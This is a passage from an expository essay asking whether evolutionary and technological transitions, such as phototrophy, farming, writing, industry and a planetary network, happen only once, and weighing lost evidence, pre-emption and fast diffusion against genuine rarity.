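Environmental windows explain when a transition began but not why it began only once, since an open window should allow several lineages to make the transition if they are ready for it. Mills and colleagues propose lost evidence and pre-emption as explanations for the single occurrence.

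### Lost evidence

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij (2006) compared 23 innovations that biologists had described as unique with 55 known to have arisen repeatedly. According to the science news site Live Science, the supposedly unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language. The repeated ones included multicellular bodies, eyes, ears and venom injection.

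The supposedly unique innovations were significantly older than the repeated ones. *Life, the Remake* (2006), a press release from the University of California, Davis, where Vermeij works, states that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old and names human language as the exception. Feathers and turtle shells are also exceptions, as both are less than 300 million years old. Still, if innovations were unique because they were difficult, it would not be obvious why the unique ones are older. We should expect this difference in age if evidence of other origins disappears with time.

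Vermeij proposed two ways that an innovation could evolve more than once but appear to have evolved only once. A small group of species may evolve the innovation independently and then die out, perhaps without leaving fossils. Or two closely related lineages may evolve it at about the same time, and after hundreds of millions of years, so many mutations have accumulated that geneticists cannot tell the two origins apart.

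To see how easily independent origins can be lost, he looked at groups that had fairly recently evolved an innovation that arose repeatedly, such as the labral tooth, a structure some sea snails use to catch prey. Among the groups with a fossil record, between 50 and 75 percent contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily vanish, and if they had lived a billion years ago, we would probably know nothing about them.

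Mills and colleagues give an example from living species. Plants and algae photosynthesize with plastids, small bodies inside their cells that descend from captured cyanobacteria. Biologists long thought that plastids had originated this way only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had captured a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and that this cyanobacterium had since evolved many of the features of a plastid. We know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than half a million species in the older lineage. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognized any fossils it left as evidence of a second origin, and the older capture would still look unique.

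The same reasoning may apply to the origin of life. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated that life could have started at least ten times on Earth with only one line surviving to the present. Their calculation shows only that this is possible, and nobody has found a trace of a line that started separately from ours.

Vermeij concluded that much of evolution would repeat itself if it ran again, though with different species and dates. Stephen Jay Gould held instead that the history of life depends on so many improbable events that a rerun would hardly ever give similar results. Others have found that history limits repetition in some respects. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites work by Conte and colleagues, who found that separate populations were less likely to adapt through the same genetic changes the longer they had been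 apart. The paper notes that the two studies looked at different types of repetition, which may explain the disagreement. Lineages can reach the same solution by different genetic routes, so both findings may be right.

More recently, Vermeij and Tracy Thomson counted novel traits in molluscs, the group that includes snails, clams and squid. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports that they identified 96, including the coiled shell and the muscular foot. In the first 96 million years of molluscan history, 46 traits appeared, or about one every 2 million years. Another 50 appeared in the 444 million years since, or about one every 9 million years, even though the number of species grew. Many of the traits later evolved again in other molluscs.

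Vermeij thinks the same pattern holds for human inventions, social structures and scientific discoveries. He argues that events are unique in the earliest stages and that later "things just get repeated over and over again." If he is right, a planetary network might look unique mainly because it is young. But he counted shells and feet, not inventions, so his idea would still need to be tested for technology.

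His two studies also fit together less neatly than they first seem to. The 2006 paper attributes the apparent uniqueness of ancient innovations largely to missing evidence, while the mollusc study treats the early burst of novelty as real. Both may be right, but in that case an innovation's great age does not by itself show that other origins have been lost. Thomson and Vermeij also found smaller bursts of new traits after mass extinctions, and suggested that the harsh conditions favoured unusual forms. Alternatively, the extinctions may have removed species that had kept such forms from succeeding.

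### Pre-emption

Pre-emption occurs when the first success of a kind prevents later independent ones by occupying their place or changing their conditions. Ecologists speak of incumbency or priority effects when the first arrival occupies the place. Charles Darwin considered pre-emption for life itself. He wrote in a letter that any suitable matter forming today "would be instantly devoured or absorbed", which could not have happened before there were living creatures.

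In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) worked out in detail how this might have happened in one case. Phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy, arose exactly twice, both times early in the history of life. It is odd that a trait easy enough to evolve twice has not evolved again in billions of years.

One of the two systems uses chlorophyll, the green pigment of plants, in a large cluster of proteins that holds at least eight pigment and helper molecules. It usually moves two to four protons across a membrane for each particle of light it absorbs, and the cell can use the resulting difference in charge for energy. The other system uses retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A, attached to a single small protein. It moves only one proton per particle of light, but the protein is so small that a cell can make many copies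 using few resources.

Burnetti and colleagues took the size, speed and yield of the chlorophyll and retinal systems from published measurements. They then calculated how each system would perform at 1,000 light levels, from near darkness to strong sunlight, with the best possible amount of extra light-gathering pigment at each level. Chlorophyll produced more energy per unit of protein and per unit of light in dim light, while retinal did better on both measures in bright light. The crossover came at about 186 micromoles of light particles per square metre per second, close to the level above which retinal is unusually common in the ocean.

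The two systems therefore divide the whole range of light levels between them. A newly evolved system would start out inefficient, and at every light level it would face a competitor that had been improving for billions of years, so it would die out before it could improve.

But the first system should then have blocked the second in the same way. Burnetti and colleagues answer that only the chlorophyll system can drive the chemical reactions that turn carbon dioxide into living matter, so even a crude early version could do something the retinal system could not. They infer that retinal came first, because an established chlorophyll system would have left no such role for retinal to fill.

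Their result is a calculation about two mature systems, and nobody has observed a third one fail. The calculation shows that pre-emption could be enough to explain why phototrophy evolved only twice. It does not show how often new systems would appear without established ones in the way, although the two early origins suggest that the innovation was not extremely difficult. Burnetti and colleagues conclude that we should stop treating origins as "independent rolls of the dice", because the first success changes the odds for all the others.

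A latecomer can succeed against an incumbent by doing something the incumbent cannot. A second planetary network might find users alongside the first if it offered, for example, a kind of secrecy that the first could not provide.

Mills and colleagues describe how an innovation can become so successful that it destroys what it needed to originate but not what it needs to continue. The astrobiologists Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call this "pulling up the ladder". For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen. Its descendants then added oxygen to the air, which would break down the delicate chemistry needed for life to begin again, but existing organisms had adapted to it.

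A first success can prevent later ones by occupying their place or by removing the conditions they need. The difference matters if the first success later disappears. In the first case, a newcomer can take its place. In the second, newcomers remain blocked until the old conditions return. If all life on Earth died tomorrow, nothing would be left to eat a new form of life, but oxygen would stay in the air for a long time and could still prevent one from arising. To judge whether people could rebuild a lost planetary network, we would likewise need to know whether the first network had merely been in the way or had used up something needed to build it.

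Pre-emption explains some cases less well than others. Alexander Booth and W. Ford Doolittle called the idea that the ancestors of today's eukaryotes drove similar cells to extinction "ecologically naive", although they thought that such cells may once have existed. For animals, the first difficulty is deciding whether the transition happened only once. Complex multicellular bodies evolved in at least four other lineages, including land plants and fungi, so Vermeij could list multicellularity as a repeated innovation. Animals are unique only if they are defined more narrowly, as multicellular organisms whose cells can swallow other cells.

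Humans are also a difficult case. Other species use tools, solve problems and learn from one another, and several human-like species once lived at the same time. Mills and colleagues suggest that our species may have prevented others from evolving high intelligence by taking over the niche for it. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

### How much a single case can show

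A worked example can show how much evidence a count of one provides. Suppose that an event would start independently an average of m times per planet if nothing blocked it, and that the number of starts on each planet follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events scattered at random through time. The probability of exactly one start is then m exp(−m), and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−m).

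The chance of exactly one start on a randomly chosen planet is about 0.09 for a rare kind of event, with m = 0.1, and 0.15 for a common kind, with m = 3. A single start on such a planet would therefore be slight evidence that the event is common, because a rare event doesn't happen at all on most planets.

But if observers could not exist without the event, none of them live on planets where it failed to happen. They have to ask how likely exactly one start is, given that there was at least one:

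m exp(−m) / (1 − exp(−m))

This is about 0.95 for m = 0.1 and about 0.16 for m = 3. A single start is now about six times as probable if the event is rare as if it is common, so accounting for the selection effect makes the evidence favour rarity instead. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up about 86 percent confident that the event is rare. However, someone whose independent reasons favoured common by ten to one should still think it more likely that the event is common.

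All of this assumes that starts do not affect one another and that every start leaves evidence. If the first start always blocks the rest, observers will find exactly one whether m is 0.1 or 3, so the count does not help distinguish between those values. If the first start blocks only some later ones, the count gives some evidence about m, but less than it would if starts were independent. The table gives the chance of finding exactly one start if each start after the first has a fixed chance of being blocked.

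| Chance that each later start is blocked | Chance of finding exactly one, m = 0.1 | Chance of finding exactly one, m = 3 | How strongly one favours "rare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The same formula applies to lost evidence if the start from which the observers descend is sure to leave traces and each of the others has a fixed chance of leaving none. So if nine out of ten other starts vanish from the record, finding only one is almost no evidence that starts are rare, just as when the first start blocks nine out of ten.

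A count of one therefore cannot show whether an event was improbable, because the count depends on two unknown quantities, one of which has to be estimated from other evidence. Vermeij's figures on small groups of species bear on how often starts disappear, and the model of light-gathering systems bears on how strongly an established system blocks new ones.

### From one planet to every planet

Kelly's claim that each planet is wired together only once is based on one planet. The Poisson example applies to this claim only with some changes. Humans existed long before the internet, so they did not need a planetary network to be here and count. A weaker selection effect remains, because people would write about the birth of the Machine only on a planet that has one.

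The count is even less informative because Kelly wrote in 2005, ten years after the event he took as the birth. Suppose, for illustration, that people could start a planetary network independently at any time and did so three times every 5,000 years on average. The chance of a second start within ten years of the first would be about 0.6 percent. Anyone who counted that soon would almost certainly have found only one network, whether such networks are rare or fairly common.

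A computer network could not exist before electricity and cheap electronics, just as animals could not exist before there was enough oxygen. The long wait before the first network is therefore also weak evidence that networks are hard to start. A fair estimate of the difficulty would count only the time since those conditions existed, which is less than a century.

A claim about every planet needs a mechanism behind it, and Burnetti and colleagues try to provide one for phototrophy. They predict from their model that any biosphere will have at most two well-developed ways of living on light, and only one if the first can both capture energy and fix carbon. Kelly makes the same sort of claim, but Burnetti and colleagues give reasons for theirs, such as the trade-off between getting more energy from each photon and getting energy faster. Their prediction is still uncertain, because life elsewhere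 might have designs with different strengths, and we can't rule that out from a single biosphere.

Telescopes may eventually provide more cases. Mills and colleagues point out that if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If the origin of life is a hard step, even simple signs of life should be rare. A survey of Earth-like planets could show how often a transition happens at least once. It would be much less useful for showing whether the transition happens only once, because oxygen in a planet's air would not reveal how many times photosynthesis had evolved there.

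### Where technology differs from biology

Researchers sometimes compare biological and technological innovation directly. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (2026) observes that many innovations in the history of life arose repeatedly with similar results, but describes a few as "Black Swan events" that happened only once and had enormous effects. It attributes their rarity to the many factors they required. A smartphone also combines many earlier inventions. But as the work on phototrophy shows, rarity can have other causes, and technology has two complications that most of biology lacks.

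The first is copying between lineages. Animals inherit their genes almost entirely from their parents, so when two distant groups have similar eyes, biologists can usually infer that the eyes evolved separately. But people copy tools from strangers and enemies. When two societies have the same device, it may have been invented only once, so historians need evidence about contact before they can count two inventions. Copying also makes pre-emption much faster. Someone who can buy or imitate a working telephone has little reason to invent one, so an invention may have a single origin because news of it spread before anyone else finished inventing it.

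Microbes are a partial exception, and may offer the closest biological parallel to a communications network. Bacteria swap genes, as the earliest organisms did. According to *Life, the Remake*, Vermeij thinks this exchange helped make the genetic code universal, because later variants could not spread. An organism with a different code would have misread its neighbours' genes, much as a computer that uses its own file format cannot read other people's files. The common code's advantage came from the number of organisms already using it, so a slightly better code would still have lacked that advantage.

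The other complication is foresight. A new way of capturing light has to be useful at once, because natural selection cannot favour it for what it may become later. People, however, can pay for an inferior system because they expect it to improve, or because they want one of their own. The European Union and China each built a worldwide satellite navigation system although the American one already covered the Earth and was free to use. Neither system originated independently, because its builders knew that the American one existed and how it worked. But both became established despite an existing system that, in nature, would probably have outcompeted a newly evolved one.

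Foresight can also make a single origin more secure. Engineers who see the advantage of a common standard may agree on one before any competition begins, and a government may forbid a second network. Bacteria have no such intentions, so a biological model cannot predict whether people would allow a second network to grow.

Time is a smaller difference, but it makes the evidence from technology better in one respect. Vermeij's missing lineages had half a billion years or more to disappear. Human technology is recent, and much of it is durable, so archaeologists have a better chance of finding a second origin. They still need cases in which copying was impossible or very unlikely. The best candidates come from societies that oceans kept apart for thousands of years, since these resemble separate biological lineages more closely than any two countries do today.

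## Which human inventions arose independently more than once

People began farming independently in at least eleven parts of the world. Factory industry began in Britain, and all the countries that industrialized later drew on what the British had done. The table gives rough counts for these and three other transitions.

| Transition | Usual count of independent origins | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
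| Farming | At least eleven | Crops and know-how passed between neighbouring regions |
| Writing | Three or four | Egyptians may have taken the idea from Mesopotamia |
| Early states | About six | Scholars disagree about what counts as a state |
| Copper smelting | At least two | People in Eurasia may have invented it once or several times |
| Factory industry | One | British methods spread so fast that others had little time to develop their own |

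### Farming, writing, states and metals

The number of recognized independent origins of farming has grown as the evidence has improved. The Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov proposed three centres of origin in 1924 and later as many as eight, according to *Toward Unifying Global Hotspots of Wild and Domesticated Biodiversity* (2020). He placed them where traditional varieties of many crops were most diverse and their wild relatives also grew. Diversity does not always indicate origin, though. Ethiopia has many kinds of barley, but its farmers got the plant from the Near East. Archaeologists now recognize at least eleven centres, each with several places where people domesticated plants or animals, according to *Let's go fishing* (2021), a study of how small-scale societies feed themselves.

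Maize shows why nobody can count independent inventions exactly. People in Mexico began to domesticate it from a wild grass about 9,000 years ago (*Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*, 2021). It was still only partly domesticated when it reached South America some 2,500 years later, and farmers in several places there finished the process separately. Because they all started with a Mexican plant, their work counts as several independent completions of one domestication, not several origins of maize farming.

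Writing has fewer independent origins. Scribes in Mesopotamia were pressing signs into clay by about 3200 BC, and Chinese diviners were carving them on bone by about 1250 BC. In Mesoamerica, the region from central Mexico into Central America, people were writing by about 300 BC. Whether Egypt invented writing independently is disputed. Its first inscriptions are about as old as Mesopotamia's and use different signs, but Egyptians of the time were importing Mesopotamian seals and imitating Mesopotamian designs. They could have heard that foreigners kept records in signs and then devised their own.

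Scholars disagree about how many times states arose independently, mostly because they define a state differently. The usual list has six that formed without an existing state to imitate: those in Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus valley, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. The Indus cities had planned streets and standard weights, but excavators have found no certain palace or royal tomb, so some scholars doubt that they had a state. Others add Hawaii, where the leading chiefs had become something like kings before Captain Cook arrived in 1778.

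Smelting, the extraction of metal from ore, began at least once in Eurasia and once in the Andes. Slag from Belovode in Serbia dates from about 5000 BC, roughly as early as any from the Near East, and archaeologists disagree about whether people in the two areas learned smelting from each other. Aboriginal Australians made no metal before Europeans came, and bronze-working probably reached China from the steppe to its north-west. Both cases count against the claim in Kelly's blog post *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) that people discovered bronze independently on each continent.

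### Telling an independent origin from a borrowed idea

Two societies may have the same invention because each made it, because one learned it from the other, or because both inherited it from common ancestors. Biologists have to sort out similar possibilities. In American Scientist (2017), the biologist Zachary Blount describes the anole lizards of the large Caribbean islands. On each island, the anoles that live on twigs have short legs, and those that run along the ground have long ones. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues found in 1998 that a twig anole's closest relatives are usually the other kinds of anole on its own island, so twig anoles must have evolved separately on each island rather than evolving once and spreading.

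Crops allow the same test. The nearest wild relative of maize grows in Mexico and that of rice in Asia, so neither crop descends from the other. This doesn't quite prove that farming had two origins, because a traveller can carry the idea of planting without carrying seeds. Archaeologists therefore also look for signs that farming developed gradually within a region. In some regions, people gathered and tended wild cereals for thousands of years before the plants became domesticated. This suggests a local origin, whereas the sudden appearance of a full set of foreign crops and animals suggests that farmers or their methods came from elsewhere.

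Tools have no genes, so archaeologists have to compare their details to judge whether they share an origin. Hunters in the Amazon and in Southeast Asia both use blowguns. According to Kelly, both groups pad their darts with fibre, poison the tips, and hold the tube with two hands near the mouth while moving its far end in small circles. He considers this a prime example of independent invention. Nearly all of these shared details help to hit an animal high in a tree, so practice could have led both groups to the same design without copying. Shared details that serve no purpose are better evidence of copying. For instance, if two scripts used the same arbitrary sign for the same word, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

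Two inventions that share no details may still not be independent, because people can borrow an idea without copying how others carried it out. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber called this "stimulus diffusion". His best-known example is Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English but knew that his white neighbours put speech on paper. By 1821, he had worked out a script in which each sign stood for a syllable of Cherokee. He took the shapes of some signs from English letters and gave them new sounds. If he had invented every shape himself, an archaeologist with no other records might have mistaken his script for an independent invention of writing. The possibility of this kind of borrowing makes the Egyptian case hard to decide.

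Some inventions may have had a single origin. The Conversation's *How a handful of prehistoric geniuses launched humanity’s technological revolution* attributes the bow to one hunter in southern Africa. It argues that people would have invented the bow repeatedly if the idea were obvious, yet the peoples of Europe, Asia and the Americas seem to have acquired it by diffusion, and Aboriginal Australians never had it. Australia is the strongest part of this argument, since people lived there for tens of thousands of years without inventing the bow. The claim about one hunter is much weaker, because bows are made of wood and string, which rot. Archaeologists mostly have to infer early bows from small stone points, so a second origin could easily have left no trace.

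### The Americas as a second run of history

Separation by an ocean is better evidence that societies invented something independently than any comparison of the inventions' details. People entered the Americas from Siberia during the last ice age, when the sea was lower and land joined the two continents. The sea covered that land at about the time the first domestic cereals appeared in the Near East, thousands of miles away. By 1492, the migrants' descendants had domesticated maize, potatoes and llamas, built cities, formed states, written books and smelted copper. Copying from the Old World cannot easily explain any of these developments.

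The separation was incomplete. The migrants brought fire, stone blades, sewing and language with them, so people in the Americas did not start from nothing. A common cause may also have affected both sides. People in distant regions began to domesticate plants at surprisingly similar times around the end of the ice age, and the change to a warmer and steadier climate may have made this possible for all of them, much as the rise in oxygen allowed several lineages to evolve large bodies. If so, the similar timing was not a coincidence, even though no region copied its farming from another.

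The Americas had some outside contact before Columbus. Norse sailors stayed briefly in Newfoundland around AD 1000, Polynesians had the sweet potato, a South American crop, and people traded across the Bering Strait. But the Norse and the Polynesians came thousands of years after American farming began and long after the first American states. Kelly adds that visitors who brought the main Old World inventions would surely have brought the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but had no carts, potter's wheels or rotating millstones.

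Kelly compared continents to test whether technology follows a fixed path. He used the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia). People in the Americas also had 22 of them. Kelly found that the order in which the innovations appeared had a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. He concluded that technology develops in the same direction wherever it develops.

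These correlations are less impressive than they look. The catalogue leaves out innovations that did not appear in all three Old World regions. Some of the order is unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. People migrating out of Africa also took their older skills with them, and inheriting the same skills would produce the same order in each region. Metalwork sometimes came before pottery, although Kelly cites the reverse order as one of the sequences that recur without any obvious reason. At Çayönü in Turkey, people hammered copper into beads and pins before anyone there made pots, and people around the North American Great Lakes worked copper thousands of years before they had pottery.

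The two runs also differed in important ways. The Incas governed millions of people without writing and kept their accounts on knotted cords, and nobody in the Americas smelted iron. With only two runs, it's hard to tell which differences were accidents. An experiment in Blount's field shows how much a small number of runs can miss. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of bacteria in separate flasks. All twelve grew fitter in similar ways, but after more than 33,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate, a substance that had been in every flask from the start. A biologist with only two of the twelve flasks would have had a five-in-six chance of missing it.

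The history of the Americas before European contact is therefore good evidence that farming, states, writing and metalworking were likely to arise more than once. It provides little evidence about industry or planetary networks, because Europeans arrived before either had appeared there, and nobody knows what people there would have built by now without that interruption.

### Simultaneous discovery

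Historians can count individual inventors for recent centuries. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people claimed to have made independently. For example, four observers discovered sunspots in 1611, and at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

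The sociologist Robert Merton later studied more than 260 such cases, which he called multiples. He thought that the lists understated how common multiples were, and that even discoveries with one known author were "imminent multiples". Researchers who learn that someone else is ahead often drop the work and leave no record of how close they came. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard described doing this himself. But Merton accepted that people could have made some discoveries generations earlier, because their main ingredients had long been available.

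The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two finders, three, four and so on. The numbers fitted a Poisson distribution. If a possible discovery has an average of μ successful finders, the chance that it has exactly k of them is

μᵏ exp(−μ) / k!

Kelly takes the Poisson fit as a sign that luck largely decides who makes a discovery, while the discovery itself is bound to come. But the formula also gives the chance that nobody makes it, which is exp(−μ). The number of discoveries with three finders, divided by the number with two, should equal μ/3. In Merton's collection, pairs outnumber threesomes by about three and a half to one, so μ is a little under 0.9, and people would miss about 40 percent of possible discoveries. The true figure may be lower, because an announcement stops others who would have succeeded later, but the fit is still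 hardly evidence that discoveries are inevitable.

Lists of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, because their compilers went looking for it. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that count cases across a whole field. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared database, usually before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same problem. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. The rate was far lower among American patents. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and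 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

Important inventions give a very different result. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the engineer and writer Brian Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, drawn from a Wikipedia list of the most significant. He found that for 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable design or seriously tried to build the invention. For 72, or 38 percent of the total, more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

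The two results are compatible, since more people work on problems that look important. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy calculated what such differences would mean if the first finder gave up. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of making the discovery each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody makes it within twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, that figure falls to 12 percent. He concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge would survive the loss of individual inventors, but many of its branches would not. Discoveries whose importance nobody can foresee are the most vulnerable, because few people are looking for them.

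Many discoveries listed as multiples were not really the same. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart studied the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. According to Kelly, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States derived it separately during the Second World War. Their versions differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis, and only two teams used the formula to guide their experiments. INSEAD Knowledge reports, from research by Michaël Bikard, that even scientific papers that count as twins vary in how closely they match. The more broadly someone describes an invention, the more inventors it will have. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may think of the same invention, but perhaps one in ten of them sees how to do it, and the number shrinks again at each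 later stage.

Independence is also often doubtful. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock started after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's product and working out how it was made. Potter excluded pairs like this when he could identify them, but admits that many others required guesswork. Inventors may also share sources, as Darwin and Wallace both drew on Malthus. Russell and Muthukrishna describe a society as a "collective brain" in which separate ideas spread until they meet, so two people may combine the same ideas at about the same time.

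Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and writers still disagree about who reached the patent office first. The coincidence makes it very likely that Americans would soon have had telephones without Bell. But both men relied on the same science and the same telegraph industry, so their case can't show that a society without telegraphs, on another continent or another planet, would have invented the telephone.

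### The Industrial Revolution

Only one industrial revolution, Britain's, arose independently, if the term means a lasting shift to factories and powered machines. Some historians think this definition makes Britain look more exceptional than it was. In *Growth Recurring* (1988), E. L. Jones distinguished growth in total output, which a rising population can produce by itself, from growth in output per person. He argued that sustained growth per person had begun several times, notably in China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), as well as in Europe. He thought people will usually improve their methods if they can keep the gains, and that growth was rare because rulers and other powerful groups took so much of those gains.

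The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that ironworks in Song China produced about 125,000 tons in 1078, roughly twice what Britain produced seven centuries later. Other historians think the estimate is too high. Growth under the Song did not lead to an industrial economy, but invaders took the northern half of the state in the 1120s, and the Mongols took the rest by 1279. The end of this growth therefore doesn't show that it would have stalled without the invasions.

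In a 2002 article, the sociologist Jack Goldstone used the word "efflorescence" for a fairly sudden rise in population, trade and output, often accompanied by new institutions and a flourishing culture. These periods lasted for generations and then levelled off. Goldstone found them in many places, including the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century and China under the Qing dynasty. He thought Britain also had an efflorescence, but that it alone turned into growth that has continued to this day, as engineers applied experimental science, and above all the steam engine, to one industry after another.

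Jones and Goldstone agree about much of the evidence. Output per person has risen for long periods several times, but only one of those rises never stopped, so the count depends on which kind of event is meant. Describing a rise as one that never stopped depends on what happened later, as does Danto's sentence about the start of the Thirty Years' War. A well-informed observer in 1780 would therefore have had trouble telling Britain's growth from an ordinary efflorescence.

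Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, argued that historians cannot determine why the industrial revolution began in England. Others had credited England's farms, science, shortage of timber and even the personality of its people. To measure how much each of these mattered, Crafts pointed out, a researcher would need to compare many countries that had industrialized independently, and there is only one. Later cases don't help much, because those countries could imitate Britain. Some of the supposed advantages may even have slowed England down, but historians can't tell from a single case.

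Crafts also thought that invention depends partly on chance. Britain's breakthrough relied on a few fairly simple machines for spinning cotton, notably James Hargreaves's jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. Even if France had been more likely to produce them first, England could still have won a race that was run only once. Crafts compared this with Walsall, a minor English football club that knocked Arsenal out of a cup competition in the 1932–33 season without anyone concluding that Walsall was the better team. An early lucky invention could also make the next ones more likely, so England's clear lead in 1790 does not prove that it had an advantage in 1740.

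The figures Crafts reproduced make a French success easy to imagine. Between 1700 and 1780, income per head rose by about 27 percent in France and 29 percent in Britain. French industrial output more than quadrupled while Britain's roughly doubled, and by 1780 French ironworks were producing more than twice as much as British ones. At least twice in the 1740s and 1750s, French inventors came close to making the spinning jenny before Hargreaves did.

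The economic historian W. W. Rostow answered Crafts in a 1978 comment, *No Random Walk*. Rostow had argued for years that Britain differed from its rivals in the scale of its effort, because more people there worked on the crucial technical problems and more businesses took up the results. This kind of evidence can bear on Crafts's question in a way that England's coming first cannot, because having more people trying would have given Britain a better chance whether or not it came first. However, France granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, which is some evidence against Rostow's view. Crafts kept looking for causes, and his *Industrialization* (2014) reviewed recent explanations for Britain's lead and the advantages that helped it to grow.

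Rostow and Crafts disagreed less about whether industry would have appeared without Britain. Rostow wrote in 1973 that it would have begun elsewhere in Europe or in the United States, probably without a long delay. Crafts thought it arguable that by 1700 the decisive inventions were almost certain to appear somewhere within a century. If they were right, industry had only one origin because the British version reached other countries before they developed their own. However, an industrial revolution in France in the 1780s would have resembled Gray's telephone, since French and British inventors shared the same European science. Industry would have had an origin as separate as that of American farming only if it had begun somewhere European methods had not reached.

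### New origins against the spread of the first

A simple model shows how much the speed of spreading matters. Suppose that a transition begins somewhere and takes T years to reach everyone else. Until then, the places that it has not reached produce new origins at random, at a total rate of r per year. The expected number of new origins is rT, so by the Poisson formula used earlier for starts on a planet, the chance of at least one more independent origin is

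1 − exp(−rT)

Let r be one origin per 2,000 years, a number chosen only for illustration. If the first instance takes 5,000 years to spread, rT is 2.5 and the chance of a second origin is about 92 percent. If it takes 100 years, rT is 0.05 and the chance is about 5 percent, even though the transition is equally difficult. The table adds other speeds and a transition that is twenty times easier to start.

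| Time that the first case takes to spread | Chance of a second origin, r = 1 per 2,000 years | Chance of a second origin, r = 1 per 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 years | 39% | almost 100% |
| 100 years | 5% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 10% |

The spreading times are realistic for some transitions. Farming took about 5,000 years to spread from the Near East to Britain, and it never reached the Americas from the Near East. Mechanized cotton spinning spread faster. Arkwright patented his water frame in 1769, and by 1790 Samuel Slater, an emigrant who had memorized the design, was using it to spin cotton in Rhode Island. Japan had mechanized mills within about a century of Arkwright's patent.

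The model treats r as constant until the last moment, but the area that can produce new origins shrinks as the first case spreads. If r falls steadily to zero over the period, the expected number of new origins is half as large. The chance of a second origin then drops from 92 to 71 percent for the slow spread and from 5 to 2.5 percent for the fast one, so it is still much higher when the spread is slow.

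Some evidence suggests that people duplicate discoveries and inventions more often when news of them spreads slowly. Wartime secrecy kept the nuclear teams apart, and six of them derived the same formula. In 2000, the American patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Clancy cites a study by Lück and colleagues, who found that the change cut the number of later applications overlapping with pending ones by 5 to 15 percent. This modest effect suggests that most overlap had other causes.

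Separated groups sometimes work on different subjects instead of repeating each other's work. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers 85 percent less often than before. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of the two sides' papers and found that the groups drifted towards different subjects. Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on that kind of problem. In the model, isolation lengthens T, but it can also lower r for a particular discovery by leading people to work on other subjects.

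Better communication might also raise r, because inventors with access to more ideas can combine them faster. If r rose fiftyfold while T fell to a fiftieth, the chance of a second origin would stay the same. This may be why Potter found no clear change between 1800 and 1970 in the share of inventions with more than one inventor. But the inventors he studied mostly belonged to the same connected world. People who have not heard of the first case will usually also lack the newer ideas that led to it, so faster communication elsewhere does little to raise their rate of invention.

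Faster communication can therefore make later transitions look unique even if they are no harder to start than earlier ones. In an extreme example from the table, a transition that spreads in ten years has only a 10 percent chance of a second independent origin, even though places it hasn't reached would start it once a century. A transition that is twenty times harder to start but takes 5,000 years to spread has a 92 percent chance.

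## Whether the world was connected before the internet

Telegraph companies and governments had connected the world by cable by 1902, 93 years before Kelly's date for the Machine's birth. That autumn the Canadian engineer Sandford Fleming sent two telegrams around the world from Ottawa in opposite directions. The eastbound message came back in about ten hours and the westbound one in about fourteen. More than three centuries earlier, ships had begun carrying American silver across the Pacific to Asia. Whether either system was the first planetary network depends on what a network has to carry, how fast, and how many people it has to reach.

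### Trade between Flanders and China

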